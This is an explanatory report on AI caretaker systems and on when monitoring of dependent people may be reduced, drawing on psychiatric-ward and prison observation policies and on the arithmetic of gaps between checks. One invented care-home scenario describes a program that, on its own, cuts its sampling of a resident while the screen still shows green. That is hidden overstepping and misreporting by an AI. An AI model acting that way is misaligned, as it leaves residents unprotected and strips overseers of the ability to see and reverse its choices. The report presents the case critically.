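# When AI caretaker systems may reduce monitoring of the people in their care

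## What is an AI caretaker, and what counts as reducing monitoring?

An AI caretaker is an AI system that watches over or supports a person who cannot fully look after themselves, and that can act, raise an alarm or change how closely it watches. The term covers both programs that read hospital records and robots that work in people's homes. Dependent people rely on somebody noticing when things go wrong, such as a nurse checking a ward at night, a care assistant walking the corridor of a care home, or a son phoning his mother every morning. Software now does part of this work.

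Monitoring can wake people and intrude on them, and it uses staff time, battery charge and computing power. Reducing it risks a monitoring gap, a period in which harm could begin and no person or machine would notice.

### The systems in use in late 2026

The least visible kind is a risk model that runs inside a hospital's patient records. It uses the measurements and test results that staff enter to estimate how likely each patient is to get dangerously worse. *P-WIN deployment* (2026) describes one that scored 1,005 patients in a children's intensive care unit every 30 minutes from January to April 2026. It flagged 73% of critical events, such as resuscitation or an unplanned breathing tube, between one and 24 hours ahead. The unit's older automatic tool caught 39%, and the clinicians' own risk meetings caught 23%. The model produced 0.21 alerts per patient per day, or about four a day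 on a unit of twenty beds. It flags patients on its own, but doctors and nurses decide how to respond. They also have to catch the events that come without such a warning, which were 27% of the total in this deployment.

Other systems use sensors installed in the room. Millimetre-wave radar detects the tiny movements of a person's chest through clothing, and software works out breathing and heart rate from them without taking a picture. *老有所依｜毫米波雷达走进卧室，AI打开养老新世界* (林 and 乐, 2026) describes a Shanghai care home, Dahua, that has put such sensors at the head of the bed and in the washroom. They track whether a resident is in bed and sound an alarm meant to prevent falls from bed, but a care worker still has to come. Vision-based monitoring, which some psychiatric wards use, estimates pulse, breathing, position or activity with a room camera.

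In private homes the sensor usually alerts people somewhere else. 林 and 乐 give the timeline of one alarm in the city of Wuxi, in which the software's only decision was to raise the alarm and people made all the later ones. At 1:10 a.m. on 16 February 2026, a radar device signalled that an elderly woman had left her bed. A call-centre worker responded within three seconds, saw that the device detected nobody nearby, and rang the woman three times without an answer. At 1:15 the worker rang her family, who went to her home and reported at 1:26 that she had slipped in the living room and had scrapes. The worker called an ambulance at 1:29.

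A cruder version covers more than 600 older people living alone in a district of Hefei. Sensors alert a community worker when a door has not moved for 24 hours, according to Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026). Family members, community workers and local officials then follow up. The district handles around a dozen alerts a day, or roughly one for every fifty homes.

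Care robots get more attention than their numbers justify. *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (ABC News, 2026) describes a pilot in New Hampshire, where a university laboratory has placed a wheeled robot in the apartment of Brian Marquis, who has dementia, and his wife Brenda. Several times a day the robot leads him through exercises or prompts him to eat and drink, and it spends much of the rest of the day at its charging station. Brenda remains his carer. *Hangzhou, i robot diventano dei nuovi "amici" per gli anziani* (CRI, 2026) mentions in a single line that a service robot made a round of checks in a Hangzhou care home in August 2026, but does not describe what the robot could do if it found someone unwell.

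Chatbots belong on the list because people in distress talk to them. More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). In May, OpenAI began offering adults an optional alert, described in its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The user names another adult, who has to accept. If software then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, the chatbot tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained people reviews the cases the software flags, aiming to do so in under an hour. The contact gets a message only if the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, and the message gives the general reason but no transcript.

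### How little these systems do alone

Systems that make care decisions on their own are rare. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2026) sorted 93 published systems for remote care by how much authority each one had. In 67 of them (72%), the software analysed, alerted or recommended, and people kept the authority to act. Another 22 had more authority. Some of these prepared or triggered an action under human supervision, and eight could carry one out within set rules without anyone confirming it first. Only four of the 93 had reached sustained use, and all four leave the action to people: wearable monitoring in assisted living, symptom monitoring for cancer patients, heart failure monitoring, and home breathing tests after lung transplants.

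The review covers journal and conference papers, so it will leave out municipal schemes like Hefei's and most consumer products. Including them would not change the overall findings much. For example, ElliQ, a commercially sold tabletop companion for older people, starts conversations unprompted, but Ragusa and colleagues note that its makers do not intend it to detect or manage clinical deterioration.

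Physical help is even further off. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, report what they believe is the first transfer from bed to wheelchair by a humanoid robot without human intervention. The robot moved a 15 kg mannequin in a replica bedroom by replaying movements it had learned in simulation. Its joints can bear about 35 kg, far less than most adults weigh. Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026), in *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, find that care robots built on language models converse fairly freely but have limited physical autonomy, and that few studies report how a caregiver should intervene when the robot is uncertain. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile. Most rated care robots favourably, but caregivers also raised worries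 about dependability and the need for human oversight.

There is therefore almost no direct evidence about AI caretakers deciding to monitor less. Much of what we can say has to come from evidence on human watchers, such as nurses and prison officers, and on AI that advises them.

The 72% figure is less reassuring than it seems, because it counts only who acts once an alert has gone out. When the software sends no alert, usually no person checks whether one was needed. A Hefei community worker sees the dozen homes that triggered an alert and has little reason to look at the others. How much this matters depends on who else is around. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) notes that care homes usually have staff on site who make scheduled rounds, whereas a person at home may go a long time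 between visits. If the software misses a problem, help might come an hour late in a care home but a day late in a private home.

### Four steps, and how each can shrink

Monitoring has four steps. A sensor or a person takes in information (sensing), someone or something works out what it means (interpreting), a warning goes to whoever can help (alerting), and that person acts (responding). This division adapts the scheme that Ragusa and colleagues use to sort their systems. Hospitals have long used a coarser division. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026) describes emergency response as having one part that detects patients at risk and another that brings them treatment. A failure at any step leaves the patient without help, so a provider can reduce monitoring at any of the four, sometimes without changing the sensors.

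The familiar way to reduce monitoring is to check less often, as when a nurse goes round every two hours instead of every hour, or a robot stays on its charger. But the frequency of checks can be a misleading measure of how closely someone is monitored. A risk model may produce a new score every 30 minutes, but the score is only as recent as the entries it is based on, and hospital staff often record vital signs late.

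Less detailed data leave less to interpret. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend blurred or abstracted views where nobody needs the detail, and stored summaries in place of raw recordings. In August 2026, 30 older households in Hangzhou received companion robots for a three-year study. One of the two models shoots no video, collects no facial data and keeps no complete conversations. 张 and 陈 (2026), in *潮声丨和机器人做三年“室友*, report that it mainly logs how often people use it. Keeping less data is a milder step than sensing less, since a device can still react to a cry for help and then delete the sound. But a usage log could not show a researcher or a doctor that somebody had sounded more confused each week.

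The alarm threshold is harder to see from outside. Hefei's system sends an alert after 24 hours without door movement. Someone who comes home at nine, closes the door and collapses at ten could lie there for 23 hours before the alert goes out. A 12-hour threshold would halve the longest possible delay but would also flag many people who had simply stayed in. Hospitals face the same trade-off. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) reports that NEWS2, the score that hospitals across NHS England compute from vital signs, produces many false positives. Each false alarm takes a nurse away from someone else. Raising the threshold saves that time but misses or delays some true alarms.

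Thresholds can also change without anyone deciding to change them. A scheme in Guangzhou monitors water and electricity use in the homes of older people who live alone, with a separate self-learning model for each household. Trips and hospital stays set off false alarms, so officials report the result of every check to the utilities, which use it to retrain the models. Retraining is a sensible response, but it may also change what counts as abnormal in a particular flat without any official having considered that flat.

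Monitoring also includes the response to what the sensors detect, so cutting response staff can reduce monitoring without changing the sensor data. If the Wuxi call centre had kept one worker on at night instead of several, the radar would still have registered the departure from bed at 1:10, but the family might not have heard about it until 1:40.

### Why anyone would want to watch less

Some reductions benefit the person directly. A resident kept awake by hourly checks may be better off with fewer, and a frightened patient may find a stranger at the door more alarming than an empty room. Some ElliQ users may also find the device's unprompted remarks intrusive.

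Privacy is a separate reason to reduce monitoring, because it applies even where monitoring does no measurable harm. *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching* (Rowlands, 2026) summarises an essay by Steven Blum, who monitors his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away with Sensi, a device that listens throughout the house and picks up coughs, toilet flushes and scraps of conversation. Blum asked for his father's consent but still wonders how well his father understands what he agreed to. A friend of Blum's argued against such monitoring, saying she would like "the right to fall down". Someone who means this accepts more danger in exchange for being left alone, a benefit that safety records don't measure.

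The remaining reason to reduce monitoring is that the system has reached its limits. Devices that process data on the spot have limited computing power, memory and battery life, networks fail, and the people who answer alarms can handle only so many. When a system reduces monitoring because of these limits, the resident still needs as much monitoring as before, so someone else has to take over. The other reasons may not require this handover. In practice, the reasons also overlap. For example, a company that stores less video saves money and protects its customers' privacy, but it will probably emphasize privacy when explaining the decision.

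### Who decided: an invented night in a care home

Why monitoring was reduced is a separate question from who decided to reduce it. Suppose a care home has radar beside twenty beds, a program that processes the signals, and a nurse and two assistants on the night shift.

An authorised step-down is a decision to move a person to a less intensive level of monitoring. Hospitals do this formally by changing a patient's observation level, which is the prescribed intensity of watching. In the care home, the nurse decides at ten in the evening to cut visits to the woman in room 4 from hourly to once every three hours, as the home's rules allow. The hourly visits have been waking the woman, she has asked for fewer, and she has been well all month. The nurse leaves the radar on, writes down the reason for the change, and sets a review for the morning. Some risk remains because the radar can detect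 that the woman has left her bed but not that she is lying awake in pain.

At ten past one a network switch fails and the radar in rooms 8 to 11 stops reporting. This is a fault that nobody chose, and its severity depends largely on what the screen at the nurses' station shows. If the screen marks the four rooms as offline, an assistant can go and look. If it keeps displaying the last reading, the staff will believe that four people are still being monitored when they are not. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ask designers to guard against this by keeping core functions running locally when the network drops and by clearly flagging whatever is delayed or unavailable.

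At 3:40 the program runs short of computing power because a restless resident in room 2 keeps setting off alarms. It stops processing the continuous signal from room 15, where a man has slept quietly for ten nights, and samples it every twenty minutes instead. No one told it to, and the screen still shows room 15 in green. This is a self-chosen gap, a gap in monitoring that the program itself decides on. If the man collapses a minute after a sample, the program can't detect it for another nineteen minutes.

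The cause of a gap in monitoring makes no difference to the man who goes unchecked, but it matters to everyone else. The nurse can explain and reverse her decision about room 4, and an engineer can repair the switch, but nobody can question a choice they do not know about. Caregivers were making such choices before software existed. For example, an assistant might decide at four o'clock that room 6 can do without its check, perhaps for reasons the nurse would have accepted if asked.

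The boundary is less clear when people delegate the decision. The home's manager might have approved a rule beforehand that lets the program sample a room every twenty minutes after ten quiet nights, provided the screen shows the change and the nurse can switch it back. The program would then be carrying out a reduction that a person had authorised, with the same nineteen minutes of risk. Guangzhou's self-learning models are somewhere near this boundary, since officials approved the method and the software works out what is normal for each home.

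## How do hospitals and prisons decide how closely to watch a person?

The nurse who cut the visits to room 4 was following her care home's rules. Psychiatric wards and prisons have much more detailed rules, because some of the people in them are at risk of suicide and a wrong decision can be fatal. Nobody wrote them for software, but they are the most developed procedures we have for deciding when to watch someone less.

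### The four observation levels

British psychiatric wards put every patient on an observation level. For *Engagement and observation*, Ashmore (2020) obtained the policies of all 61 NHS organisations that run mental health wards in England and Wales, and 51 of them had four levels. A typical current example is RDaSH's *Supportive therapeutic observation policy*, which covers wards in Rotherham, Doncaster and South Humber.

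General observation is the minimum for every patient. Staff find each patient at least once an hour and check that they are safe. If the patient is asleep, staff must see the patient's head and confirm that they are breathing, and must go in to check if there is any doubt. Between rounds, staff should know roughly where everybody is but need not keep anyone in sight.

Intermittent observation is for patients who might seriously harm themselves or others but are not in immediate danger, and for some patients with physical health problems. Staff check on them at an interval the clinical team sets, usually between five and 30 minutes, and continue through the night unless the team has written down a reason not to. When the concern is self-harm, staff vary the interval so that the patient can't predict the checks. A nurse in charge with more than four patients on this level must follow a local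 procedure for keeping staffing safe, and call a manager if that fails.

Under "within eyesight" observation, a staff member keeps the patient in view day and night and writes a summary every hour. The team can limit this observation to certain times or situations. Visitors do not normally take over the watching, but the staff member may sit far enough away to let them talk privately with the patient.

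Staff stay within arm's length of the patients at highest risk so that they can step in immediately. They do so even while the patient washes or uses the toilet, when the staff member should be of the same gender as the patient. Only staff who already know both the ward and the patient may carry out this observation.

The biggest change in safety comes between intermittent observation and keeping the person within eyesight. Intermittent observation and every less intensive level always leave gaps in monitoring, which should disappear once the person is constantly in sight.

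These descriptions are clearer than the labels hospitals give them. Ashmore found 14 different names for intermittent observation and 22 for arm's length. Of the 29 organisations that numbered their four levels, 10 used 1 for the closest watching and 19 used 1 for the lightest. Twenty years earlier, Bowers, Gournay and Duffy (2000), in *Suicide and self-harm in inpatient psychiatric units*, found that "close" observation meant a check every 15 minutes in some hospitals and a nurse's continuous presence in others. A temporary nurse could easily misinterpret such a label, and so could a program that reads "level 1" in the record of a patient who has just arrived from another hospital.

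### Suicide watch in prisons

American federal prisons use suicide watch for prisoners at imminent risk. Under federal regulations, the prisoner stays in a room set aside for the purpose, where observers working in shifts watch them constantly and log significant behaviour. The observers may be staff or, if the warden agrees, trained prisoners. Staff who think a prisoner is in immediate danger can start a watch before a psychologist arrives. Only the prison's suicide prevention coordinator (usually its chief psychologist) or the coordinator's deputy can end the watch, and only after seeing the prisoner face to face and judging that the danger is no longer imminent.

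Prisons in England and Wales use a case-management procedure called ACCT, short for Assessment, Care in Custody and Teamwork. Any member of staff can open a case. A manager makes an immediate plan to keep the prisoner safe, a trained assessor interviews the prisoner, and a review meeting follows, normally within a day. The review team decides how often staff must check on the prisoner and talk with them. It also lists problems that need attention, such as a debt to another prisoner or lost contact with a child. Staff check at irregular times, for the same reason that RDaSH varies its intervals.

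The team can close the case only at a review, once it judges that the risk has fallen and the agreed support is in place. This test is more demanding than asking whether anything bad has happened lately, because the team has to show that the prisoner's circumstances have changed. Somebody follows up with the prisoner after the case is closed.

Both systems rely on people to do the closest watching. In England and Wales, constant supervision means a staff member stays within sight of the prisoner and near enough to intervene. Lindsay Hayes, who wrote widely used guidance for American prisons and jails, accepts cameras as a supplement to staff observation but never as a substitute. A camera helps only if someone is looking at the screen, and that person still has to reach the cell. Hayes also accepts observation by fellow prisoners only as a supplement, so the federal rule is looser than this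 guidance.

### How a level comes down

RDaSH gives the example of a patient whom staff kept within eyesight because of a high suicide risk. The patient now shows signs of recovery, and the team wants to step down to intermittent checks.

The team starts with the hourly notes in which the staff who sat with the patient recorded how the patient seemed, any risky behaviour and any significant events. At least once every 24 hours, a registered professional also sets aside time to talk with the patient and can use the conversation to review the level of observation. The patient takes part in the decision, as do family or carers where appropriate.

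The multidisciplinary team, meaning the doctors, nurses and other professionals responsible for the patient, then sets the new level. It decides how often staff will check on the patient, whether they will vary the times, and what will happen at night. Staff enter the level in the electronic record and put the intervals in the care plan. They also have to tell the staff who will do the checks, since a nurse on the night shift may not have been at the meeting.

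That last step is a handover, a transfer of responsibility for watching someone that is complete only when the receiver accepts it. At the start of each shift, RDaSH expects the nurse in charge to know where every patient is and, where possible, to speak briefly with each one. If a patient moves to another ward while on an enhanced level (any level above general), staff there must keep that level for at least 48 hours and until the team has reviewed it. The rule presumably exists because the new staff barely know the patient. When a period of enhanced observation ends, staff discuss it with the patient.

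The procedure is careful, but it relies on weak evidence. *Annual Report 2026* (Appleby, Kapur and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from the National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health (NCISH), which collects data on suicides across the UK by people recently under mental health care. For 81% of those who died between 2013 and 2023, staff had judged the immediate risk to be low or absent at the last contact. *Against the stream* (Veale, 2019) cites research in which ratings of low, medium and high risk did not distinguish the inpatients who later died from those who did not. Veale, a London psychiatrist, notes that these ratings still determine observation levels.

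A quiet week under close observation is also ambiguous, because the observation may be why it was quiet. The ten quiet nights in room 15 of the invented care home were weak evidence too, since they showed how the man slept but not what would happen if he became ill between samples.

Raising the level of observation is usually much easier than lowering it. Ashmore recorded who could make each decision. Four policies did not specify who could start enhanced observation and 16 did not specify who could lower it, so the two columns cover 57 and 45 policies.

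| Who decides | Start enhanced observation | Lower it |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse alone | 18 | 5 |
| Any mental health practitioner | 4 | 0 |
| A doctor and a nurse together | 35 | 17 |
| The nurse in charge and one other professional | 0 | 5 |
| The multidisciplinary team | 0 | 18 |

A nurse could start enhanced observation alone under about a third of the policies, but could lower it alone under only one in nine. Eight of the 18 organisations that let the team decide when to lower observation also required the consultant's approval. All the organisations preferred a team decision for raising an existing level, but 28 accepted that a nurse might have to act alone and quickly. Bowers and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their 2000 survey of randomly sampled trusts (local NHS organisations). Nurses could start observation alone in half of the trusts, while 63% required doctors and nurses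 to agree before ending it.

Bowers and colleagues thought the difference probably reflected the greater risk to patients when observation ends. Raising a level unnecessarily means the patient loses some sleep and privacy and the ward loses staff time, but lowering it wrongly may lead to the patient's death. Fear of blame may also make staff slow to lower a level. Veale reports a widespread view among colleagues that hospitals keep up night checks because they fear criticism from a coroner or regulator.

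Making it harder to lower a level is sensible, but it can keep people under observation for longer than they need. If a nurse raises a patient's level early on a Saturday morning and only the full team can lower it, the patient may have to wait until the team meets, even if the crisis passes within hours. Daily reviews reduce the delay. Another problem is that 49 of Ashmore's 61 policies gave no information on who could end enhanced observation altogether. Bowers and colleagues also cite two studies in which nurses frequently made unofficial changes based on their own judgement, which creates a self-chosen gap when the change means fewer checks.

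The largest reductions in monitoring often happen without any change in observation level. Permission to leave the ward reduces monitoring, even if nobody records it as a reduction. Appleby and colleagues found that 49% of the psychiatric inpatients who died by suicide between 2013 and 2023 had left the ward with the agreement of staff. Discharge reduces monitoring further, and about 205 people a year died within three months of it.

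England recently began requiring services to contact patients within 72 hours of discharge. Over the same period, the days with the most deaths in the first week after discharge shifted from the third and fifth to the fourth and sixth. Appleby and colleagues worry that the early contact may have postponed some deaths without preventing them. The shift could be chance, since there were only about 20 deaths on each of the two peak days in 2020–2023. If the shift is real, one check after monitoring is reduced isn't enough, and whoever makes that check needs to ask what is likely to happen over the following days.

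### Does watching prevent deaths?

The main British study of this question, NCISH's *In-patient suicide under observation* (2015), examined suicides by psychiatric inpatients under enhanced levels of observation across the UK from 2006 to 2012. There were 124 such deaths, or about 18 a year, and 91% occurred under intermittent observation. Researchers also asked patients and staff what they thought of observation and the alternatives.

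In *Suicide by mental health in-patients under observation*, Flynn, Nyathi and colleagues (2017) analysed 113 such deaths in England and Wales, five of which happened under constant observation. Less experienced staff were doing the observing in half of the deaths. The ward was busy in 35% and short of staff in 24%. The researchers also linked the deaths to staff who did not know the patient and to departures from procedure. They advised using only experienced and skilled staff, and setting observation levels by clinical need rather than available resources.

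NCISH concluded that observation, especially intermittent observation, was not working safely enough. It wanted the NHS in England and Wales to have every suicide under observation independently investigated and to classify each one as a "never event", a serious incident that proper precautions should prevent.

The researchers studied only deaths, so they could not count the patients whom observation had saved. They also could not tell whether inexperienced staff were over-represented. If such staff carry out half of all observation, we would expect them to be present at about half of the deaths even if they were as good at it as other staff. The finding is still plausible, since a nurse who has known a patient for a fortnight can notice changes that a stranger would miss.

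The 91% figure also partly reflects the larger number of patients on intermittent checks. Ashmore cites an earlier study in which 47% of patients had intermittent observation during their first two weeks and 16% had observation within reach, a ratio of about three to one. The ratio of deaths was about ten to one. On this rough comparison, there were about three and a half times as many deaths per patient under intermittent observation, even though staff presumably reserved constant observation for the people they were most worried about. The comparison mixes different years and hospitals, and ignores how long patients spent on each level. But it suggests that the number of patients explains only part of the difference, and the gaps between checks are the obvious candidate for the rest.

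One of the 61 organisations in Ashmore's review had no intermittent level of observation, judging that it gave at-risk patients too many opportunities to come to harm. Four others banned five-minute checks, reasoning that anyone who needed them should be on a higher level. Nine organisations allowed five-minute checks.

The City-128 study, published in 2008 by a team led by Len Bowers, is more favourable to intermittent checks. It compared 136 acute psychiatric wards in England, using staff reports of self-harm, observation and other events from the end of each shift. Wards that used more intermittent observation had less self-harm, while the amount of constant observation made no detectable difference. Wards with more qualified nurses and fuller programmes of activities also had less self-harm.

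City-128 and the Inquiry's study are compatible, because they measured different things. Self-harm is far more common than suicide, and regular visits from a nurse might reduce it without stopping a patient who is determined to die. City-128 also compared wards during a single period and didn't change anything on them. A ward with many patients in crisis will use more constant observation and have more self-harm, which could hide a real benefit from constant observation. The most reasonable reading is that intermittent checks probably help patients at moderate risk but are unsuitable for someone in immediate danger.

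More recent national figures are mixed. Appleby and colleagues estimate that 66 inpatients died by suicide in 2023. The annual number fell by 45% between 2013 and 2023, and the rate per admission fell by 35%, but neither has improved since 2020. The proportion of these deaths that happened on the ward rose from 36% in 2013–2016 to 47% in 2020–2023. Observation doesn't explain all of the long fall, since hospitals also made their wards physically safer. The rising share of deaths on the ward is worrying for anyone relying on observation, because staff are supposed to be watching patients there.

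Of the 1,052 inpatients who died by suicide in the UK between 2011 and 2021, 28% were under enhanced observation, compared with 15% in the Inquiry's earlier study. The difference could mean that observation has become less effective, that hospitals now put more of their patients on enhanced levels, or that the two counts used different definitions. We can't tell without knowing how many patients were on each level and for how long.

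### What watching costs

The clearest harm is to sleep. At night, a member of staff typically opens a hatch in the door or comes into the room, then shines a torch on the patient's face, switches on a light or shakes the patient awake. Veale reports many complaints from patients, who often can't get back to sleep. Poor sleep worsens most psychiatric disorders and weakens people's control over their emotions. Veale therefore argues that intermittent checks at night may raise the risk of suicide during the day and lengthen hospital stays.

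Veale also doubts that the checks prevent many deaths. At Veale's request, the Confidential Inquiry searched its records and found that 54 of the 338 inpatient suicides with a known time from 2011 to 2016 (16%) happened between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., a third of the day. At night, Veale would use constant observation for patients in immediate danger and let the others sleep under general observation.

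The argument about sleep is convincing, but the argument about deaths is less so. Fewer people may die at night partly because staff check on them. Veale also uses the 91% figure as though it covered all inpatient suicides, when it covers only those under enhanced observation, about 15% of the total. Most of the other deaths were among patients on general observation, the level Veale would move people to, though some of these patients were away from the ward. Since most patients are on general observation, these deaths don't show that it is dangerous, but they do weaken the claim that night-time deaths overwhelmingly occur under intermittent checks.

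General observation also varies between organisations, which creates a practical problem. Veale takes it to mean a check once or twice a shift, but 40 of the organisations in Ashmore's review required one every hour. If a patient at RDaSH moved from half-hourly checks to general observation, staff would still check on them every hour of the night.

A trial is unlikely to settle whether fewer night checks would lead to more deaths. Veale calculates that it would need about 250,000 patients, based on roughly two night-time deaths per 10,000 admissions. Appleby and colleagues' more recent figures imply a rate closer to one per 10,000, so the trial would have to be even larger. Veale proposes that researchers measure sleep, symptoms and length of stay, which requires far fewer patients. For patients at low risk, the known and common harm of broken sleep seems a good reason to reduce night checks,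 provided staff can quickly increase them again.

Observation can also damage trust. Ashmore quotes the psychiatrist George Savage, who complained in 1884 that patients under constant watch called their watchers "tormentors", and that some took the watching as a dare to harm themselves. Bowers and colleagues review later studies in which patients disliked constant observation and nurses found it stressful. Lost trust affects safety because a patient who resents a nurse is less likely to tell that nurse about a bad night.

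Close observation also takes a lot of staff time. Trusts told Bowers and colleagues that enhanced observation lasted 72 hours on average and, in rare cases, up to 100 days. Keeping one person beside a patient for 72 hours takes nine eight-hour shifts. One psychiatric hospital in an earlier study spent $450,000 a year on observation, a fifth of its nursing budget. When a ward covers the work with its existing staff, the other patients get less attention.

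Emergency departments struggle to provide the observation they consider necessary. According to Nation.Cymru's *New data finds around half of high-risk mental health patients not properly*, in 2025 staff appropriately observed an average of 48.6% of patients at medium or high risk of self-harm and of leaving the department, up from 29.1% in 2023. The figure dropped below 35% during a busy period in early December.

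Many clinicians think staff should use the time they already spend watching patients to engage with them, by talking, doing things together and finding out what is wrong. In *patients at risk of self harm continuous observation*, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) defines continuous observation as engaging with a patient as well as observing them. NCISH likewise wants observation to be part of a wider plan for managing risk, with staff and patients agreeing on the balance between watching and engagement where possible.

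Hospitals endorse therapeutic observation more readily than they plan for it. All 61 organisations in Ashmore's review agreed that observation should be supportive and therapeutic, but their policies used the word "observation" 9,222 times and "engagement" 863 times, and only 14 of the organisations defined engagement. RDaSH acknowledges that a nurse doing an hourly round of the whole ward often has no time for a conversation, so it treats checking and engaging as separate tasks for patients on general observation. Veale points out that the best thing staff can do for most patients at night is let them sleep.

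On 26 November 2026, England's health safety investigators at HSSIB published *Mental health* (2026), an investigation into the care of a patient who self-harmed on an adult mental health ward. They wanted to understand how providers can keep people at risk of self-harm safe while respecting their dignity and human rights. They also intended the investigation as a model for NHS organisations, which have to look into such incidents themselves.

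Some evidence suggests that engaging with patients can replace part of the watching. Ashmore describes a 2001 report by Dodds and Bowles, who replaced observation with structured activities tailored to each patient and saw self-harm, suicide, violence and absconding fall. Other teams cut their use of the two closest levels of observation by engaging more with patients. These reports come from services that were keen to change, and other improvements could have contributed. City-128's finding about activities is consistent with them, although activities are also easier to run on a calm ward with enough nurses.

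## How much risk does a gap between checks create?

Hospitals and care homes check people every 15 minutes, every hour or every four hours largely out of convention. Briggs, Kostakis and colleagues (2024), in *Safer and more efficient vital signs monitoring protocols*, point out that NHS rules on how often to measure pulse, breathing and other vital signs come from expert opinion backed by little data. Simple arithmetic can provide some of the missing justification, and it applies equally to a nurse doing rounds and a program sampling a radar signal.

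### The critical window

Suppose a care home resident collapses and needs help within five minutes. This is the critical window, the time between the start of a harmful event and the point at which help comes too late. If an assistant checks on the resident every 15 minutes and the collapse is equally likely to start at any moment, the chance that a check comes in time is 5/15, or one in three, because the collapse must start in the last five minutes before a check. In general, if the window is w minutes and checks are t minutes apart, the chance is w/t when t is longer than w. When t is equal to w or shorter, a check always comes in time.

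Cutting the visits to one an hour lowers the chance to one in twelve. But whether that interval is safe depends on the kind of event. For a resident who has slipped to the floor unhurt and can't get up, hourly visits might be enough to prevent lasting harm.

The formula also assumes that whoever looks will notice the problem, so it can underestimate how many problems real checks miss. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on patients recovering from surgery. Nurses taking measurements every four hours missed more than 90% of the episodes in which a patient's blood oxygen stayed low for a full hour. The formula predicts that they would miss 75%.

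One likely reason is that nurses usually wake patients before assessing their breathing, according to *Research and clinical implications of emerging evidence*. Opioid painkillers can make a sleeping patient's breathing stop repeatedly. Waking the patient ends these pauses for a while, so the nurse may record a normal result. More checks of this kind would interrupt more sleep and still miss much of the danger.

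A recent check therefore gives only limited reassurance. *Postoperative Respiratory Impairment Is a Real Risk for Our Patients* cites an analysis of legal claims over breathing failure caused by opioids, where 42% of the events occurred within two hours of a nursing check. This figure doesn't necessarily mean the nurses were careless. If they checked every four hours and the events occurred at random, we would expect about half to fall within two hours of the last check.

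Khanna and colleagues tested the effect of letting staff see patients' readings all the time. Surgical patients on two American wards wore a wrist monitor, and nurses checked all of them every four hours. In one group, staff also saw the monitor's readings and received its alerts. In the other, the readings stayed hidden unless they became extreme. Among the 798 higher-risk patients analyzed, the typical time with low oxygen over 48 hours was 71 minutes with visible readings, compared with 104 minutes with hidden ones. Four patients died in the group with visible readings and seven in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed abnormal readings are much more common than deaths, and the trial was too small to show how many deaths the extra monitoring would prevent.

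### Fixed, random and evidence-driven checks

Fixed intervals work less well when the check itself helps cause the event. An assistant's visit might wake a resident, who gets up to use the toilet as the assistant leaves and collapses on the way. The next visit is almost 15 minutes away, so with a five-minute window the assistant misses every collapse of this kind.

Random intervals avoid the problem. After each visit, a computer could draw the time until the next one from an exponential distribution with an average of 15 minutes. However long it has been since the last visit, the chance of another in the next five minutes is then always 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 28%. The assistant therefore reaches about 28% of collapses in time, whenever they start.

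All the schedules below average one visit every 15 minutes. The percentages are the chances of a visit within five minutes of a collapse.

| Time between visits | Collapse at a random moment | Collapse just after a visit | Longest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 15 minutes | 33% | 0% | 15 minutes |
| Anywhere from 10 to 20 minutes | 33% | 0% | 20 minutes |
| Anywhere from 0 to 30 minutes | 31% | 17% | 30 minutes |
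| Exponential | 28% | 28% | No limit |

Varying the interval by a few minutes doesn't help a resident who collapses as the door closes, because the next visit is still at least ten minutes away. The exponential schedule does help, but about one gap in 20 lasts longer than 45 minutes, and most eight-hour nights would contain at least one. When events are unrelated to the visits, no random schedule with the same average interval can do better than the fixed one. A care home with no reason to think that its checks set off falls would do better with regular rounds, or with the 0-to-30-minute schedule if it isn't sure whether they do.

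A monitoring program can also use what it has just detected to decide when to look again. In *Sense Less, Miss Less*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) simulated a mobile phone base station that uses its radio signals to detect arm and leg movements lasting under a second. Each look takes capacity away from phone users. The program keeps a running score, which falls when a look suggests stillness and rises when it suggests movement. When the score drops below zero, the program stops looking, and the score rises a little at each skipped turn until looking resumes.

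With a medium budget of looks, this method caught 65 of 148 movements within a fifth of a second, while regular bursts of looking caught 23. Across all budgets, it caught between 1.5 and 4.2 times as many as regular bursts did. It still missed 86% of movements on the smallest budget, so good timing only partly makes up for looking too rarely. The method also works only for events that give some sign while they are still happening.

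The score cannot fall below a set minimum, which limits how long the program can go between checks. In the invented care home, the program sampled room 15 less often after ten quiet nights. Under Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's rule, the pause after ten quiet nights would be no longer than the pause after a few quiet checks.

### How risk builds up on a real ward

Briggs and colleagues used records of more than 400,000 hospital admissions to estimate the chance that a patient would die, have a cardiac arrest or need unplanned intensive care before the next check. They made separate estimates for each value of NEWS, the predecessor of NEWS2. For a patient scoring 2, the chance was 0.09% over six hours and 0.37% over 24 hours. For a patient scoring 6, it was 0.43% over two hours. By this measure, leaving the first patient unchecked for 24 hours is slightly safer than leaving the second unchecked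 for two.

Small risks add up because about three-quarters of all checks are on patients scoring 2 or less. Briggs and colleagues modelled one schedule that would check patients scoring 0 to 3 every 12 hours and most of the sickest patients more often than before. It would cut the work of checking by about a third, but they warn that it would probably raise the total risk across the hospital.

The patient scoring 2 has four times the risk over a period four times as long, so the total risk for the day is about the same whether the day contains one gap or four. The model therefore estimates how much could happen between checks, but not how much of it a check would have prevented. The patients in the data were all receiving ordinary hospital care, so trials that reduced the checks are better evidence of what checks prevent.

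### Rare events and false alarms

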